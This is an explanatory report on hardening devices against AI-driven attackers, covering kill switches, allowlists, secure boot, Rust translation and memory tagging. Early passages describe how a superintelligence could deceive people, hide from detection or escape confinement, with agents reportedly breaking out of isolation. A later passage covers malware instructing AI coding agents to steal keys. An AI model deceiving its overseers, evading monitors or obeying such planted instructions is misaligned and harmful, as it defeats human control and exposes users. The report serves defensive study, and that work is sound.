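People are another weak point. Encryption protects a message only between the device that encrypts it and the device that decrypts it, so an ASI could deceive the person who writes the message. It could also watch someone type a password and then keep sending the "All-OK" message itself. Or it could persuade most of the public that no such AI exists, so that they would oppose using the switch. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy largely agree, writing that manipulating people into turning off the switch voluntarily "seems the easiest way" to defeat it. They would ban unsupervised conversation between an ASI and humans, which would rule out ordinary use of any chatbot that capable.

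The most damaging objection is that nobody may know when to send the signal. An intelligent opponent would stay hidden until it could no longer be stopped. The paper calls reliable detection on unprepared devices "most likely impossible", which is why it relies on hardware installed beforehand. The dead-man's switch does not solve this problem, because people who have noticed nothing will keep sending "All-OK".

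Detection is difficult even on a company's own systems. Axios reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring was tested against 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. It missed 20 of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight in every trial. A worm that spreads noisily would be easier to notice than an AI that waits, so this objection is also weaker for the malware that researchers have built so far.

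The critic would rather confine an AI to one well-built computer than defend the world's devices against it, because one computer is much simpler to secure. This is sensible for a laboratory, although confinement can fail, as it did when supposedly isolated OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Confinement also gives no protection against criminals, who have no reason to confine the models they use.

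Wittkotter and Yampolskiy argue that the measures would be worth their cost even if a superintelligence never appeared, because they would also reduce ordinary cybercrime and make infrastructure more resilient. Wittkotter elsewhere cites a news report that put the annual damage from cybercrime at $10.5 trillion by 2025. That figure is hard to believe, since it is about a thousand times Halstead and Righetti's estimate for NotPetya and roughly a tenth of the world's yearly economic output.

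The argument could hold with a much smaller figure, but the benefits would go to people other than the buyers paying for the hardware. If the added hardware cost $10, a $55 TV box would become 18% more expensive. A buyer whose box joins a botnet may never notice, while the victims of the botnet's attacks pay for the damage. Equipping every device might therefore benefit society as a whole but not happen unless governments required it.

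### Hardening the world around an AI

The plan is based on the idea that people should secure an AI's surroundings as well as, or instead of, the AI itself. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy cite theoretical results, one of them Yampolskiy's own, according to which nobody can reliably control or contain a superintelligence that rewrites its own code. They argue that these results concern safety features inside the AI's code and do not cover barriers outside it. An outside barrier does not have to predict what the AI will think. It can have flaws too, but people can inspect it before the AI arrives.

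Peterson, Miller and Duettmann make this argument more precisely in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. They write that a world safe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that surpasses humans, would already be safe from cyberattack. They connect the two through formal security, a mathematical proof that a program cannot break certain rules. If the proof is correct and its assumptions hold, no attacker can break those rules, however intelligent. Their main example is seL4, a small operating system kernel with such a proof, which withstood a full-scale simulated attack.

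The proof for seL4 assumes that the chip behaves as its designers specified, but a manufacturer could have built in a backdoor. Peterson and colleagues describe a way to make such tampering much harder, using reprogrammable chips with a randomised layout. They estimate that these would be at least ten times slower than ordinary chips and conclude that hardly anyone would adopt them. An attacker could also deceive the people who run a secure system, although Peterson and colleagues doubt that people are gullible enough to release an AI just because it talks them into it.

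They think getting security techniques adopted is harder than inventing them. Engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but the world has built a software industry worth trillions of dollars using other methods. They think a security mechanism that costs even 3% more than an insecure one is unlikely to spread widely. Small companies have little reason to pay for it, because attackers prefer larger targets, and by the time a company has grown, it can afford to manage its insecurity instead of removing it. They don't expect a disaster to change this. After a major breach, they think, organisations would spend more on familiar methods that do not work, because unfamiliar ones look risky in an emergency.

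They propose that secure systems grow gradually inside existing ones, work alongside them and eventually replace them, as personal computers replaced mainframes. They compare this to earthquake codes that require owners to reinforce old buildings when they renovate. They also want to avoid central control, whereas the Kill-ASI plan depends on a single decision that takes effect on every device. Anyone who seized the authority to send that signal would gain power over devices everywhere. A gradual approach avoids that danger, but it is slower and would leave most devices unprotected if a serious worm appeared in the next few years. Wittkotter himself, in *Safe Development of Hacker-AI Countermeasures*, doubts that defenders could succeed if they began only after such an attack.

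*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, distinguishes a "central system", which makes decisions, from the "peripheral systems" through which it affects the world, such as weapons, laboratories or power grids. A superintelligence connected to nothing outside itself can do no harm, whereas a person of ordinary intelligence who controls a dangerous system can kill millions. Sotos therefore recommends assuming the worst about the central system and limiting what the peripheral systems can do.

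Sotos supports this with a simple model. Suppose N people or machines could each end civilisation, and each does so with probability P in any year. The median time civilisation survives is then about ln 2 / (N × P). With 3,000 such people and a probability of one in a million, the median is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same probability raises N to 3,001 and shortens the median by only 28 days.

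The result depends on that equal probability. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which counts as 50,000 extra people. In the 3,000-person example, this would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. Sotos argues that 50,000 dangerous people are likely to exist before such a machine does, mainly because of advances in biotechnology, the paper's main subject. The numbers are therefore a poor reason to dismiss superintelligence, but they support securing dangerous systems that people can already misuse.

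Sotos also argues that defence against a much more intelligent opponent is not hopeless. Even a brilliant plan may need physical things that take time to make or obtain, and defenders can use that time. Hardened devices could also delay an AI by denying it computers to run on and machines to control.

Sotos would therefore start with the systems that could do the most damage, whereas Wittkotter wants to protect everything because a Hacker-AI could hide anywhere. Sotos notes that networks supplying food, water and energy are connected to the internet without safeguards like those on nuclear weapons. There are far fewer of these networks than light bulbs, and their operators can decide what to do without waiting for billions of consumers to replace anything.

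## Letting only approved software run, and checking it with separate hardware

Much of what Wittkotter proposed already exists in some form. iPhones run only software that Apple has approved, most PCs check the software that starts Windows, and many devices contain a separate security chip. All of these rely on cryptographic hashes and digital signatures.

### From a developer's signature to a running program

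Wittkotter's register would store a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint of its contents. SHA-256, the most common hash function for this purpose, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A device can therefore recognise a large program by comparing its 32-byte hash with the stored one.

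The simplest allowlist is a list of such hashes. It is exact, but someone has to add an entry for every new version of every program. Digital signatures avoid this work. A developer creates two linked keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anyone may have. To sign a program, the developer's computer calculates the program's hash and combines it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the resulting signature, but only the private key can produce a valid one. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation that the device already accepts, that a public key belongs to a named developer.

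When the program reaches a device, the operating system calculates the hash again and uses the developer's public key to check that the signature matches. It then checks the certificate against a few public keys that came with the device, known as trust anchors. It also checks a denylist of software and certificates that their issuers have revoked. Finally, it applies a policy, which might allow any program with a valid signature or only those signed by certain developers.

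A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless. The protection therefore depends on who may sign and how carefully those signers are vetted.

### Who approves software on phones and PCs

Apple's iPhone has the strictest rules of any mass-market device about what software can run. Every app needs a signature that leads back to Apple, and the operating system checks each piece of a program's code as it loads. Since 2024, iPhone owners in the European Union have been able to use other app stores, but Apple still checks and signs the apps in those stores.

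By default, Windows runs almost any program, sometimes after a warning. Companies can turn on App Control for Business, which runs only software whose signer or hash is on the company's list. This works well on a shop till that runs the same few programs for years, but office staff need new programs on their laptops all the time, and someone has to approve each one. Microsoft introduced a version for homes, Smart App Control, in 2022. It allows programs that a Microsoft online service predicts to be safe, and allows unfamiliar programs only if they have a valid signature. For its first few years it worked only on fresh installations of Windows 11, so PCs upgraded from an older version could not use it.

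Google is moving Android from the open model towards the strict one. Android has always let owners install apps from outside Google's store (sideloading). Under the new rules, developers must prove their identity to Google and register their apps, wherever they distribute them. The rules took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September 2026, according to *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026). A worldwide rollout will begin in January 2027 and take several months, according to *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026).

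Owners can still install an unregistered app, but only after changing a hidden setting, unlocking the phone, confirming that nobody is pressuring them, restarting and waiting 24 hours. They can also use ADB, a tool developers use to control a phone from a computer.

Google told developers that registered apps already account for over 99% of installations, so the rules should cause little disruption. The extra protection comes from covering the remaining installations, which may matter a lot because Google has found malware to be 90 times more common in sideloaded sources than in its own store, according to a summary by daily.dev. But that figure compares app sources and does not measure how much malware identity checks would prevent. A criminal can still register with a borrowed identity. The checks mainly make it harder for someone to return under a new name after Google has blocked their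 malicious app.

The new rules have two larger gaps against worms. First, they cover only certified devices, which have passed Google's compatibility tests, and many off-brand TV boxes of the kind that made up much of the Kimwolf botnet are not certified. Second, they still allow ADB, and Kimwolf spread largely through ADB connections that such boxes had left open.

Google's rollout shows how quickly a software-only rule can spread when one company controls the software. Google announced the plan in August 2025 and began enforcing it 13 months later. The rule applies to phones running Android 7.0 (released in 2016) or newer, so nobody has to buy a new phone.

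### A chain of checks from power-on

An operating system that malware has altered cannot reliably enforce an allowlist. Secure boot addresses this by checking software in stages, starting when the device powers on. A small program stored permanently in the chip checks the firmware's signature before running it. The firmware does the same for the boot manager, the program that loads the operating system. The boot manager checks the kernel, and the kernel checks drivers and applications. If a check fails, the device stops or loads a spare copy.

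On PCs, the firmware's part of this process is called Secure Boot, and it uses a hierarchy of keys. ManageEngine's *Your fleet's firmware certificate is expiring* explains that the PC maker's platform key authorises a key exchange key, which authorises changes to an allowlist and a denylist of boot software. Nearly every Windows PC has a Microsoft key exchange key, so Microsoft can update both lists through Windows Update.

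Nothing checks the first stage of startup, so it has to be trustworthy from the start. A root of trust provides this stage. It is a small hardware component whose checks the rest of the device relies on. It typically holds the first code to run, stored in memory that nobody can rewrite, and a hash of the maker's public key, burned permanently into the chip. It may also hold a secret key unique to that device and a counter used to block older firmware. Many cheap processors support this, but the device maker has to burn in the hash and switch the check on, and some makers don't.

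Designs differ mainly in how much they do and who can inspect them:

- A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip or an equivalent part of the processor, and Windows 11 requires one. It stores keys and records which software started, but does not itself block anything.
- Apple's Secure Enclave is a separate processor inside the main chip, with its own startup code and encrypted memory. It holds keys that the iPhone's main processor can ask it to use but cannot read.
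- OpenTitan is a complete root-of-trust chip with a public design, which Google and its partners began in 2019. Outsiders can inspect it, as Wittkotter and Yampolskiy wanted for their watchdogs, and production of commercial chips began in 2025.
- Caliptra is an open design that chip makers build into data-centre processors and GPUs. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started it in 2022.

A root of trust can also let a device prove to another machine what software it is running, which is called attestation. While the device starts, each stage calculates the hash of the next one and sends this measurement to the TPM. The TPM does not simply store the latest value. It combines each measurement with the value already in a register:

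new value = SHA-256(old value, followed by the measurement)

The final value therefore depends on all the measurements and their order. Malware that starts later cannot restore the expected value without resetting the machine, because software can add to the register but cannot overwrite it.

Another machine, such as a company's login server, then sends the device a random number. The TPM signs this number together with the register values, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number stops malware from replaying an answer that the device gave when it was clean. The server checks the signature and compares the values with those of approved software. If either check fails, the server can refuse the device access to the network.

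Attestation lets a clean machine decide whether to trust the device, which helps with Wittkotter's concern that malware could deceive any detector on the infected device. But it covers only the software the device measured as that software loaded. If an attacker takes over a program after it loads, the register values stay the same, so attestation does not detect the attack.

### A changed firmware file on a router

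Suppose an attacker adds a small malicious program to the firmware a manufacturer provides for its home routers. The attacker then logs in to one of those routers with its factory-set password and uploads the altered file as an update through the settings page.

A router that doesn't check the file installs it and restarts with the malware inside its firmware. On most routers, pressing the reset button erases only the settings, so the malware remains. The router may look and work as before for years.

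A router that checks signatures calculates the altered file's hash, finds that it does not match the maker's signature and rejects the update. The attacker cannot produce a new signature without the maker's private key. A more skilled attacker might avoid the update check by exploiting a flaw in the running system and writing the altered firmware directly into storage. Secure boot would catch this at the next restart, and the router would load its spare copy or wait for a repair. If the router also supported attestation, the internet provider could detect the change and contact the owner.

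The attacker could instead upload an old firmware version that the maker signed but that has a known flaw. Both signature checks would accept it, so the router also needs the counter that blocks older versions.

Even with all of these checks, the attacker still knows the password, so malware could run in the router's memory until the next restart and then get back in with that password. The main benefit to the owner is that restarting the router and changing the password would remove the attacker, whereas without the checks the malware could survive both steps.

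### Attacks that use approved software

An attacker who exploits a memory-safety error can redirect an approved program while it runs, as EternalBlue did with the Windows kernel, and the program's signature stays valid. Apple and others limit such attacks by stopping most programs from turning data into new code, but an attacker can often build the attack from pieces of existing code. Preventing the error requires safer languages or processors.

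A script is a text file of commands that another program carries out. Windows includes one such program, PowerShell, for administrators. An allowlist that approves PowerShell without limits lets any script run through it. PromptSteal needed only ordinary Windows commands. App Control can restrict PowerShell to a safer set of functions when a script is not on the company's list. Blocking every built-in tool is rarely practical, because administrators need many of them.

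Attackers can also steal signing keys. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, contained drivers signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. In 2023 criminals published data stolen from the PC maker MSI, including keys that some of its PCs use to check their firmware. A certificate authority can revoke an ordinary certificate within days, but some of the MSI keys matched hashes burned permanently into the chips, so no update could replace those keys.

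AI agents add a newer way around allowlists, because a single approved program can now do almost anything its user asks in plain language. In August 2025, attackers hid malicious code in Nx, a popular set of programming tools. The code looked for AI coding agents already installed on the victim's computer and instructed them to search for passwords and keys. The agents were legitimate programs with valid signatures, and allowlists don't check the instructions that approved programs receive. A company can reduce the danger through containment, a separate defence from allowlisting that limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach.

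### How BlackLotus and PKfail defeated secure boot

Secure boot can accept software with known flaws, because a signature stays valid after someone finds a flaw in the signed software. Criminals began selling malware called BlackLotus for $5,000 in October 2022. In March 2023, the security company ESET confirmed that it could bypass Secure Boot on a fully updated Windows 11 PC, the first malware in real use known to do so. BlackLotus exploited a flaw in the Windows boot manager that Microsoft had repaired in January 2022. Updated PCs had the repaired version, but their firmware still accepted the old one, so BlackLotus installed its own copy of the old version. The attacker needed administrator rights to install the malware, which then started before Windows and could turn off Windows' defences.

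The remedy was to add the old boot managers to the denylist, but this would also have stopped older recovery disks and backups from starting. There were also too many old versions to list one by one in the firmware's small memory. Microsoft therefore planned to revoke the 2011 certificate that all of them relied on. Each PC could safely apply the revocation only after it had a new certificate and a new boot manager. Microsoft released the first protections in May 2023 but left them off by default. Under its published plan, revocation would become compulsory no earlier than January 2026, four years after the original patch.

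PKfail, which the security company Binarly disclosed in July 2024, was a failure at the top of the key hierarchy. The firmware supplier AMI had given PC makers a sample platform key for testing, whose label included the words "DO NOT TRUST". Several makers shipped it anyway, on hundreds of models over 12 years, and someone had published the private half of one such key online. An attacker with that key and administrator rights could add any malware to the PC's allowlist, and Secure Boot would then let it run. The denylist could not prevent this, because the attacker could change it too. Makers had to replace the platform key through a separate firmware update for each model, and models that were no longer supported generally received none.

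Neither failure involved breaking the cryptography. In both cases, companies had accepted something they should not have, and withdrawing that acceptance took years.

### Replacing the certificates on a billion PCs

In 2026 Microsoft had to replace the Secure Boot certificates on almost every Windows PC because those it had issued in 2011 were expiring. The change affected more than one billion devices, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and Microsoft called it the first global, large-scale certificate update to Secure Boot. The replacement tests how fast an industry can change a trust anchor when it knows the deadline years in advance and nobody is attacking.

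Microsoft was slow to prepare the replacement of its Secure Boot certificates. It announced the work in February 2024 (Ogbuanya, *Updating Microsoft Secure Boot keys*, 2024), but the new certificates only started to reach PCs through monthly updates in October 2025 (Microsoft, *Secure Boot certificate deployment guide and tools*, 2025). The first group of "high confidence" PCs, those Microsoft considered safest to update automatically, followed in January 2026 (Microsoft log, 2026). The old certificates were due to start expiring in June 2026 (Hicks, *Windows Secure Boot UEFI Certificates Expiring June 2026*, 2025).

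If the update steps happen in the wrong order, a PC may have a boot manager signed with the new certificate but firmware that accepts only the old one, and it may not start, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Clarifies June 2026 Secure Boot Deadline as Certificate Expiration Nears*. Some PCs might also ask for the recovery key to their encrypted disk, which many owners would struggle to find. Malwarebytes' *Your Windows PC has a security deadline in June 2026* (2026) relays a report that updates failed on thousands of PCs with outdated firmware. In July, after the first certificates had expired, Microsoft suspended the update on some Windows 11 PCs because their firmware was incompatible, according to Clubic's *Microsoft reconnaît un problème avec les nouveaux certificats Secure Boot* (2026).

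The best measurements come from Microsoft's own roughly 500,000 Windows devices, described in *Keeping the enterprise secure by default* (2026). Microsoft began work in 2024, tried the certificate update on about 35,000 devices, where it succeeded 95% of the time, and started the full rollout in February 2026. After 70 days, 86% of the devices had the new certificates, and by mid-August 97% did, with a failure rate below 1%.

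On these figures, the share of devices still waiting halved about every 25 days at first, and then about every six to eight weeks. The 25-day figure makes the rollout look faster than it was, because it counts newer machines that came with the certificates already installed. The remaining 3%, about 15,000 devices, included meeting-room systems and virtual machines. Microsoft had to work with manufacturers on new firmware for its 15,000 meeting-room devices, which run a customised version of Windows.

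Few organisations could do better than Microsoft, which wrote the software and could call on its own engineers. If the rest of the world also reached 97%, about 30 million PCs would still lack the certificates. The real number is probably higher. Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) states that PCs on unsupported versions of Windows, including Windows 10 unless the owner has enrolled for extended updates, will not receive them. *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (Collins, 2026) reports that some older PCs may never get them because their makers no longer issue firmware updates. Replacing old PCs helps, since almost all PCs shipped in 2025 already had the new certificates.

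A PC that missed the change still starts and installs ordinary Windows updates, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026). However, it can no longer receive repairs and revocations for the software that runs before Windows. The security company Eclypsium points out that past revocations of this kind were responses to BlackLotus and to an earlier flaw called BootHole. On a PC without the new certificates, the next such attack would keep working as long as the PC was in use.

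An emergency change would be harder. If someone had stolen one of Microsoft's keys, the company would have had to do the same work without two years of testing, and every shortcut would have raised the risk that PCs would not start. Certificates will also keep needing replacement. Those that PCs use to recognise genuine Windows Update servers expire in May and June 2027, and administrators will need to act on some versions of Windows, according to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026).

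### Who controls the list

Whoever decides what software a device may run has power over its owner. The campaign Keep Android Open objects that Google will require developers to pay a fee, accept its terms and provide government identification, even if they only want to share an app with friends. It argues that people bought their phones on the understanding that they could run whatever they chose. It also quotes F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps, which calls the rules an "existential threat".

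Keep Android Open goes too far in saying that every unregistered app will be blocked "with no opt-out", because owners can opt out through the 24-hour procedure. Google's *Android developer verification* says that most people will notice no difference and that experienced users will still have a choice. Students and hobbyists can also get accounts for sharing apps with a limited number of people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Android Dev Verification Amid Openness Debate*.

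The concern about power is harder to answer, because a company that can block malware can also block an app that a government dislikes. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers, after the Justice Department asked it to. People in the United States then had nowhere else to get the app, because iPhones accept only approved apps. An identity requirement could also expose developers who work anonymously for good reason, such as those who write tools for avoiding censorship. A single worldwide register like Wittkotter's would further concentrate the power to block software.

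PCs show that strong checks do not require such control. Most owners can turn Secure Boot off or add their own keys in the firmware settings, and versions of Linux start on the same machines. Chromebooks, Google's inexpensive laptops, have a developer mode that lets owners install another operating system, but turning it on erases their data and makes the laptop display a warning at every start. However, if owners can turn off a check, a fraudster can talk them into doing so, which is why Google added the waiting period and the question about pressure.

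Protection against worms can leave owners with more freedom than protection against phone fraud, because a worm does not rely on persuading the owner. The device only needs a switch that software cannot operate, such as a physical button held down during startup, to allow unapproved software. Malware arriving over the network could not press the button, and the owner could press it without anyone's permission. The button would not protect people from fraud, and it would slightly raise the price of each device. But it would let makers lock cheap devices by default without giving one company the final decision over what billions of people may run.

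## Removing memory errors with safer languages and processors

Allowlists do little against an attacker who takes over an approved program while it runs. Attackers often do this through memory-safety errors, which are bugs that let a program read or write memory it should not. Programmers can prevent most of these errors by using a memory-safe language, and some processors stop a program when one occurs.

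### How one extra byte changes a program

Suppose a router's settings page keeps a short record for each visitor. The record has eight bytes for the visitor's name, followed by one byte that is 1 for an administrator and 0 for anyone else. The program copies any name it receives into the record without checking the name's length.

| Name the visitor sends | Bytes 1 to 8 | Byte 9 (administrator?) |
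|---|---|---|
| Anna | "Anna" and four empty bytes | 0 |
| Eight letters, then a byte with the value 1 | The eight letters | 1 |

The second visitor is now an administrator without having entered a password. Space set aside for data, like these eight bytes, is called a buffer, and writing past its end is a buffer overflow. Real attacks more often overwrite an address the processor uses to find its next instruction, which lets the attacker choose what runs. EternalBlue relied on a buffer overflow.

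An overflow is a spatial error, because the program uses memory outside the area it was given. A temporal error happens when a program uses memory at the wrong time. In the most common case, use-after-free, a program gives up a piece of memory but keeps its address, called a pointer. The system then reuses the memory for something else, such as a list of access rights, and anything the program writes through the old pointer changes that list.

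Both kinds are common in C and C++, the languages of most operating systems and firmware, because programmers must track the size and lifetime of every piece of memory themselves. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) attributes up to 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities to memory-safety errors. That figure comes from counts by Microsoft and Google's Chrome team from around 2019 and 2020, so it describes software written mostly in C and C++. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, thinks a safer language would have caught 80% of the Linux kernel's past published flaws, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026). In Android, however, memory-safety errors fell from about 76% of vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025.

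### Rust and the fall in Android's memory errors

Google credits much of this fall to Rust, a language that rules out most memory errors before a program runs. Its compiler, which turns source code into instructions for the processor, rejects programs that break its rules for using memory. Every piece of memory has one owner within the program, and the compiler arranges for it to be freed when the owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program can borrow the memory, either several at once to read it or one at a time to change it, but none can keep using it after the owner is gone. A program containing a use-after-free breaks this last rule, so it does not compile.

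Rust prevents spatial errors by storing the length of each buffer and checking each access against it while the program runs, unless the compiler can prove that the access is safe. In the router example, the program would stop when it tried to write the ninth byte, so the write could not create an administrator.

Java and Python also prevent memory errors, but they use a garbage collector, a background process that looks for memory the program no longer needs. Rust does not use one (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026, *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*), so it suits kernels and other software that needs predictable timing. Some low-level work, such as controlling hardware, does not fit Rust's rules. Programmers can mark the code for that work as "unsafe" and take responsibility for it themselves.

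Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell in share and in number, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google achieved this by writing more and more of its new code in Rust and continuing to repair the rest, without rewriting most of its old code. Its analysis links the improvement to new and actively developed code.

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. The comparison favours Rust somewhat, because researchers have had much longer to search the older code, and a single flaw is a small sample. But even if nine more flaws were hidden in the Rust code, C and C++ would still have about 500 times as many per line.

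Google fixed the one flaw, a buffer overflow in an image library, before release. It would have done little harm on most phones, because Android's standard memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs, surrounds large pieces of memory with guard areas that no program may touch. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, which need the most attention, although Vander Stoep finds them much less error-prone than C or C++.

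Rust has also saved Google work. Changes written in Rust spend about 25% less time in review than those in C++, and Google rolls back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Security measures don't usually save work, and this may help Rust avoid the problem that Peterson and colleagues described, in which an overhead of even 3% keeps a safer technique from spreading.

Rust needs no new hardware, so an ordinary update can bring it to any device whose maker still issues updates. The main limit is the amount of old code. The Linux kernel, which is also the core of Android and many routers, had 120,019 lines of Rust out of 31 million in version 7.3, or 0.39%. More than half of the Rust lines were copied from outside libraries. Android's improvement took six years, at a company with full control of its code and plenty of Rust programmers.

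### Translating old C code with AI

Translating old code could be faster than waiting for new code to replace it. The US agency DARPA runs a programme, TRACTOR, to automate translation from C into Rust. DARPA wants the translated code to match the work of a skilled Rust developer, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests it.

A translation can compile and still be no safer, because a tool can mark everything as unsafe. Okhravi and colleagues found a subtler case in which one team's translation contained a safe version of a function, but also an unsafe wrapper that did all the work itself and never used the safe version. They count unsafe operations but still need people to judge which were necessary.

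Intel's translator, IDEAS, makes the compiler reject any unsafe code in the core of the translation. It gives a language model one function or data structure at a time, starting with those the others depend on. It then connects the new Rust to the remaining C and runs the available tests before continuing. Arvinte and Cornelius, who work on the tool, tried it on 80 TRACTOR projects of 150 to 3,000 lines each. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 75 of the translations passed all their tests when the model had feedback from those tests as it worked, and 73 passed without that feedback.

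They also translated a much larger program, with about 112,000 lines of C: the command-line example for libgit2, a library for managing versions of source code. The model calls cost about 55 cents for each of 4,600 pieces, or roughly $2,500 in total. The result compiled without any unsafe code, but some commands crashed immediately. A developer with an AI assistant needed eight hours and another $6.50 to get the standard benchmark running and one important command working exactly as before. The repair was cheap, but it did not show that the rest of the program still worked.

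Companies have started to use AI for such rewrites in their own products. AI agents translated the more than 535,000 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Google used AI to rewrite giflib, a C library for reading GIF images, in Rust. It tested the new version with differential fuzzing, which means giving both versions many generated inputs and looking for differences in their output. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the new version was as fast as the old one but that such translations still needed human oversight.

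Thorough comparison with the original C matters because most translators' own evaluations overstate the quality of their translations. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) surveyed 34 translators that use language models and tested the published translations from the 11 whose released code could be run. It found defects in translations from all 11. Of the 160 defects in total, 93 caused wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs. In one case, a command to print the last three bytes of a file printed the last three lines.

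The translators' own checks had accepted 86 defective translations, and for 81 of these the checks had never compared the two versions on an input that revealed the defect. The true number of defects is probably higher, because when Hassnain planted bugs to test his own method, it caught as few as 20% of them for one translator. Some of the tools used older models such as GPT-4o, so tools with newer models may do better. IDEAS was not among the 11 tools tested.

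Human programmers make similar mistakes when they rewrite old software. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, now uses Rust versions of its basic commands, such as those for copying and deleting files. An audit found 113 issues in them, and Ubuntu's maker published 44 as vulnerabilities, but none was a memory-safety error. Because of one bug, mistyping the command for stopping a program could stop every program the user was allowed to stop. Replacing memory errors with other bugs is usually worthwhile in software that receives data from strangers, because a memory error can give an attacker complete control. A maker would still have to test the new version carefully before sending it to millions of devices.

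Model costs probably won't hold translation back. IFP, a US think tank, has proposed translating 100 million lines of critical code to secure it. At the price Intel paid, the model calls would cost about $2.3 million. IFP considers human review the main bottleneck.

Code for embedded devices will be harder to translate, since Arvinte and Cornelius still list low-level firmware among their unsolved problems. Translated code can run on existing hardware, but it has to be installed as an update, and a company that has stopped patching a router is unlikely to translate its firmware.

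### Memory tagging

Processors can catch many memory errors in C code that nobody has rewritten. Arm, whose designs are in nearly all phones, published a method called the Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) in 2019. It works as follows:

1. When a program requests memory, the allocator picks one of 16 tags and attaches it to each 16-byte block of that memory.
2. The allocator puts the same tag into the pointer it returns, in bits that the address does not use.
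3. Each time the program uses the pointer, the processor compares the two tags. If they differ, the processor reports an error and the operating system can stop the program.
4. When the program frees the memory, the allocator changes the tag, so old pointers no longer match.

Neighbouring pieces of memory get different tags, so an overflow from one into the next fails. But tagging would not help in the router example, because the name and the administrator byte are in the same record and share a tag. Apple acknowledges that tagging can miss overflows within a single piece of memory but calls them extremely rare.

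An attacker can sometimes reach memory further away, or memory that the system has reused several times, where the tags may match by chance. With 4-bit tags, this happens about one time in 16. If the system chooses new tags after each crash, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (15/16)ⁿ, which is 51% after 11 attempts and 95% after 47.

So many crashes might attract attention on a single phone, but a worm can spread its attempts over many devices. Out of a million vulnerable devices, the first attempt would succeed on about 62,500, and the other 937,500 would stop the attacked program. Tagging would therefore slow the worm and produce crash reports that could reveal it, but somebody would have to collect those reports and act on them. Tagging protects better against an exploit that has to guess two independent tags, which would succeed on only about 3,900 of the million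 devices at the first attempt.

An attacker who can find out the tag does not need to guess it. Modern processors start work on instructions before knowing whether they will be needed, and small differences in timing can reveal the data they handled. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* notes that researchers have used such a leak, called a side channel, to bypass MTE on Google's Pixel phones.

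Apple judged the original MTE too weak for constant use as a defence, partly because the processor did not check access to untagged memory, and partly because an optional mode reported errors only after a short delay, during which attackers could act. Apple worked with Arm on an improved version, published in 2022, and built its own system, Memory Integrity Enforcement, around it. The system was introduced with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air in September 2025. It is always on, checks every tagged access immediately and protects the kernel and more than 70 other system processes. Apple also designed its chips so that tag values do not affect speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed.

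Google's phones had memory tagging before Apple's did, but owners have to turn it on through a programme for people at high risk. GrapheneOS, an alternative operating system popular on Pixel phones, also used a similar protection before Apple did, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple’s new memory protection?* (2025).

A 4-bit tag for every 16 bytes takes up about 3% of the tagged memory, which agrees with the figure in 8kSec's *Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) on iOS Deep Dive*. Checking the tags also takes time and chip area. Apple reduced this overhead by relying on its memory allocators to protect large pieces of memory and using tags only for small ones. It reports minimal loss of speed but does not say how much chip area the system needs.

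Apple's attack team worked on the system from 2020 to 2025. The team tried to rebuild attacks that spyware companies had used against earlier iPhones, substituting other flaws where necessary, and could not get any of them to work. This was a demanding test, but Apple was judging its own product, and the team did not have today's AI models.

In May 2026 TechRadar reported that researchers at the security company Calif had got past Apple's protection, using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to build a working attack on the kernel of a Mac with an M5 chip in five days. The researchers were specialists with early access to a powerful model, so this does not mean that criminals can do the same cheaply. But five days is a short time for the kind of attack that Apple meant to make much more expensive.

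Memory tagging requires a processor that supports it, so a software update can't add it to an older device. Older iPhones do get the improved allocators, which are software. The cheap TV boxes and routers in botnets such as Kimwolf would need new chips for tagging.

### CHERI

CHERI is a more thorough hardware method that does not depend on guessing. The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International began developing it in 2010. CHERI replaces each ordinary pointer with a capability, which contains an address, the limits of the memory it may reach, and permissions for actions such as reading, writing or running code. The processor checks the limits and permissions at every access and stops the program if it breaks them.

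A program can narrow a capability before passing it on but cannot widen it. It also cannot make a capability out of ordinary data, because a hidden bit marks each genuine capability and the processor clears that bit if anything tampers with the contents. The processor will therefore reject a false address that an attacker sends over the network, however many times the attacker tries.

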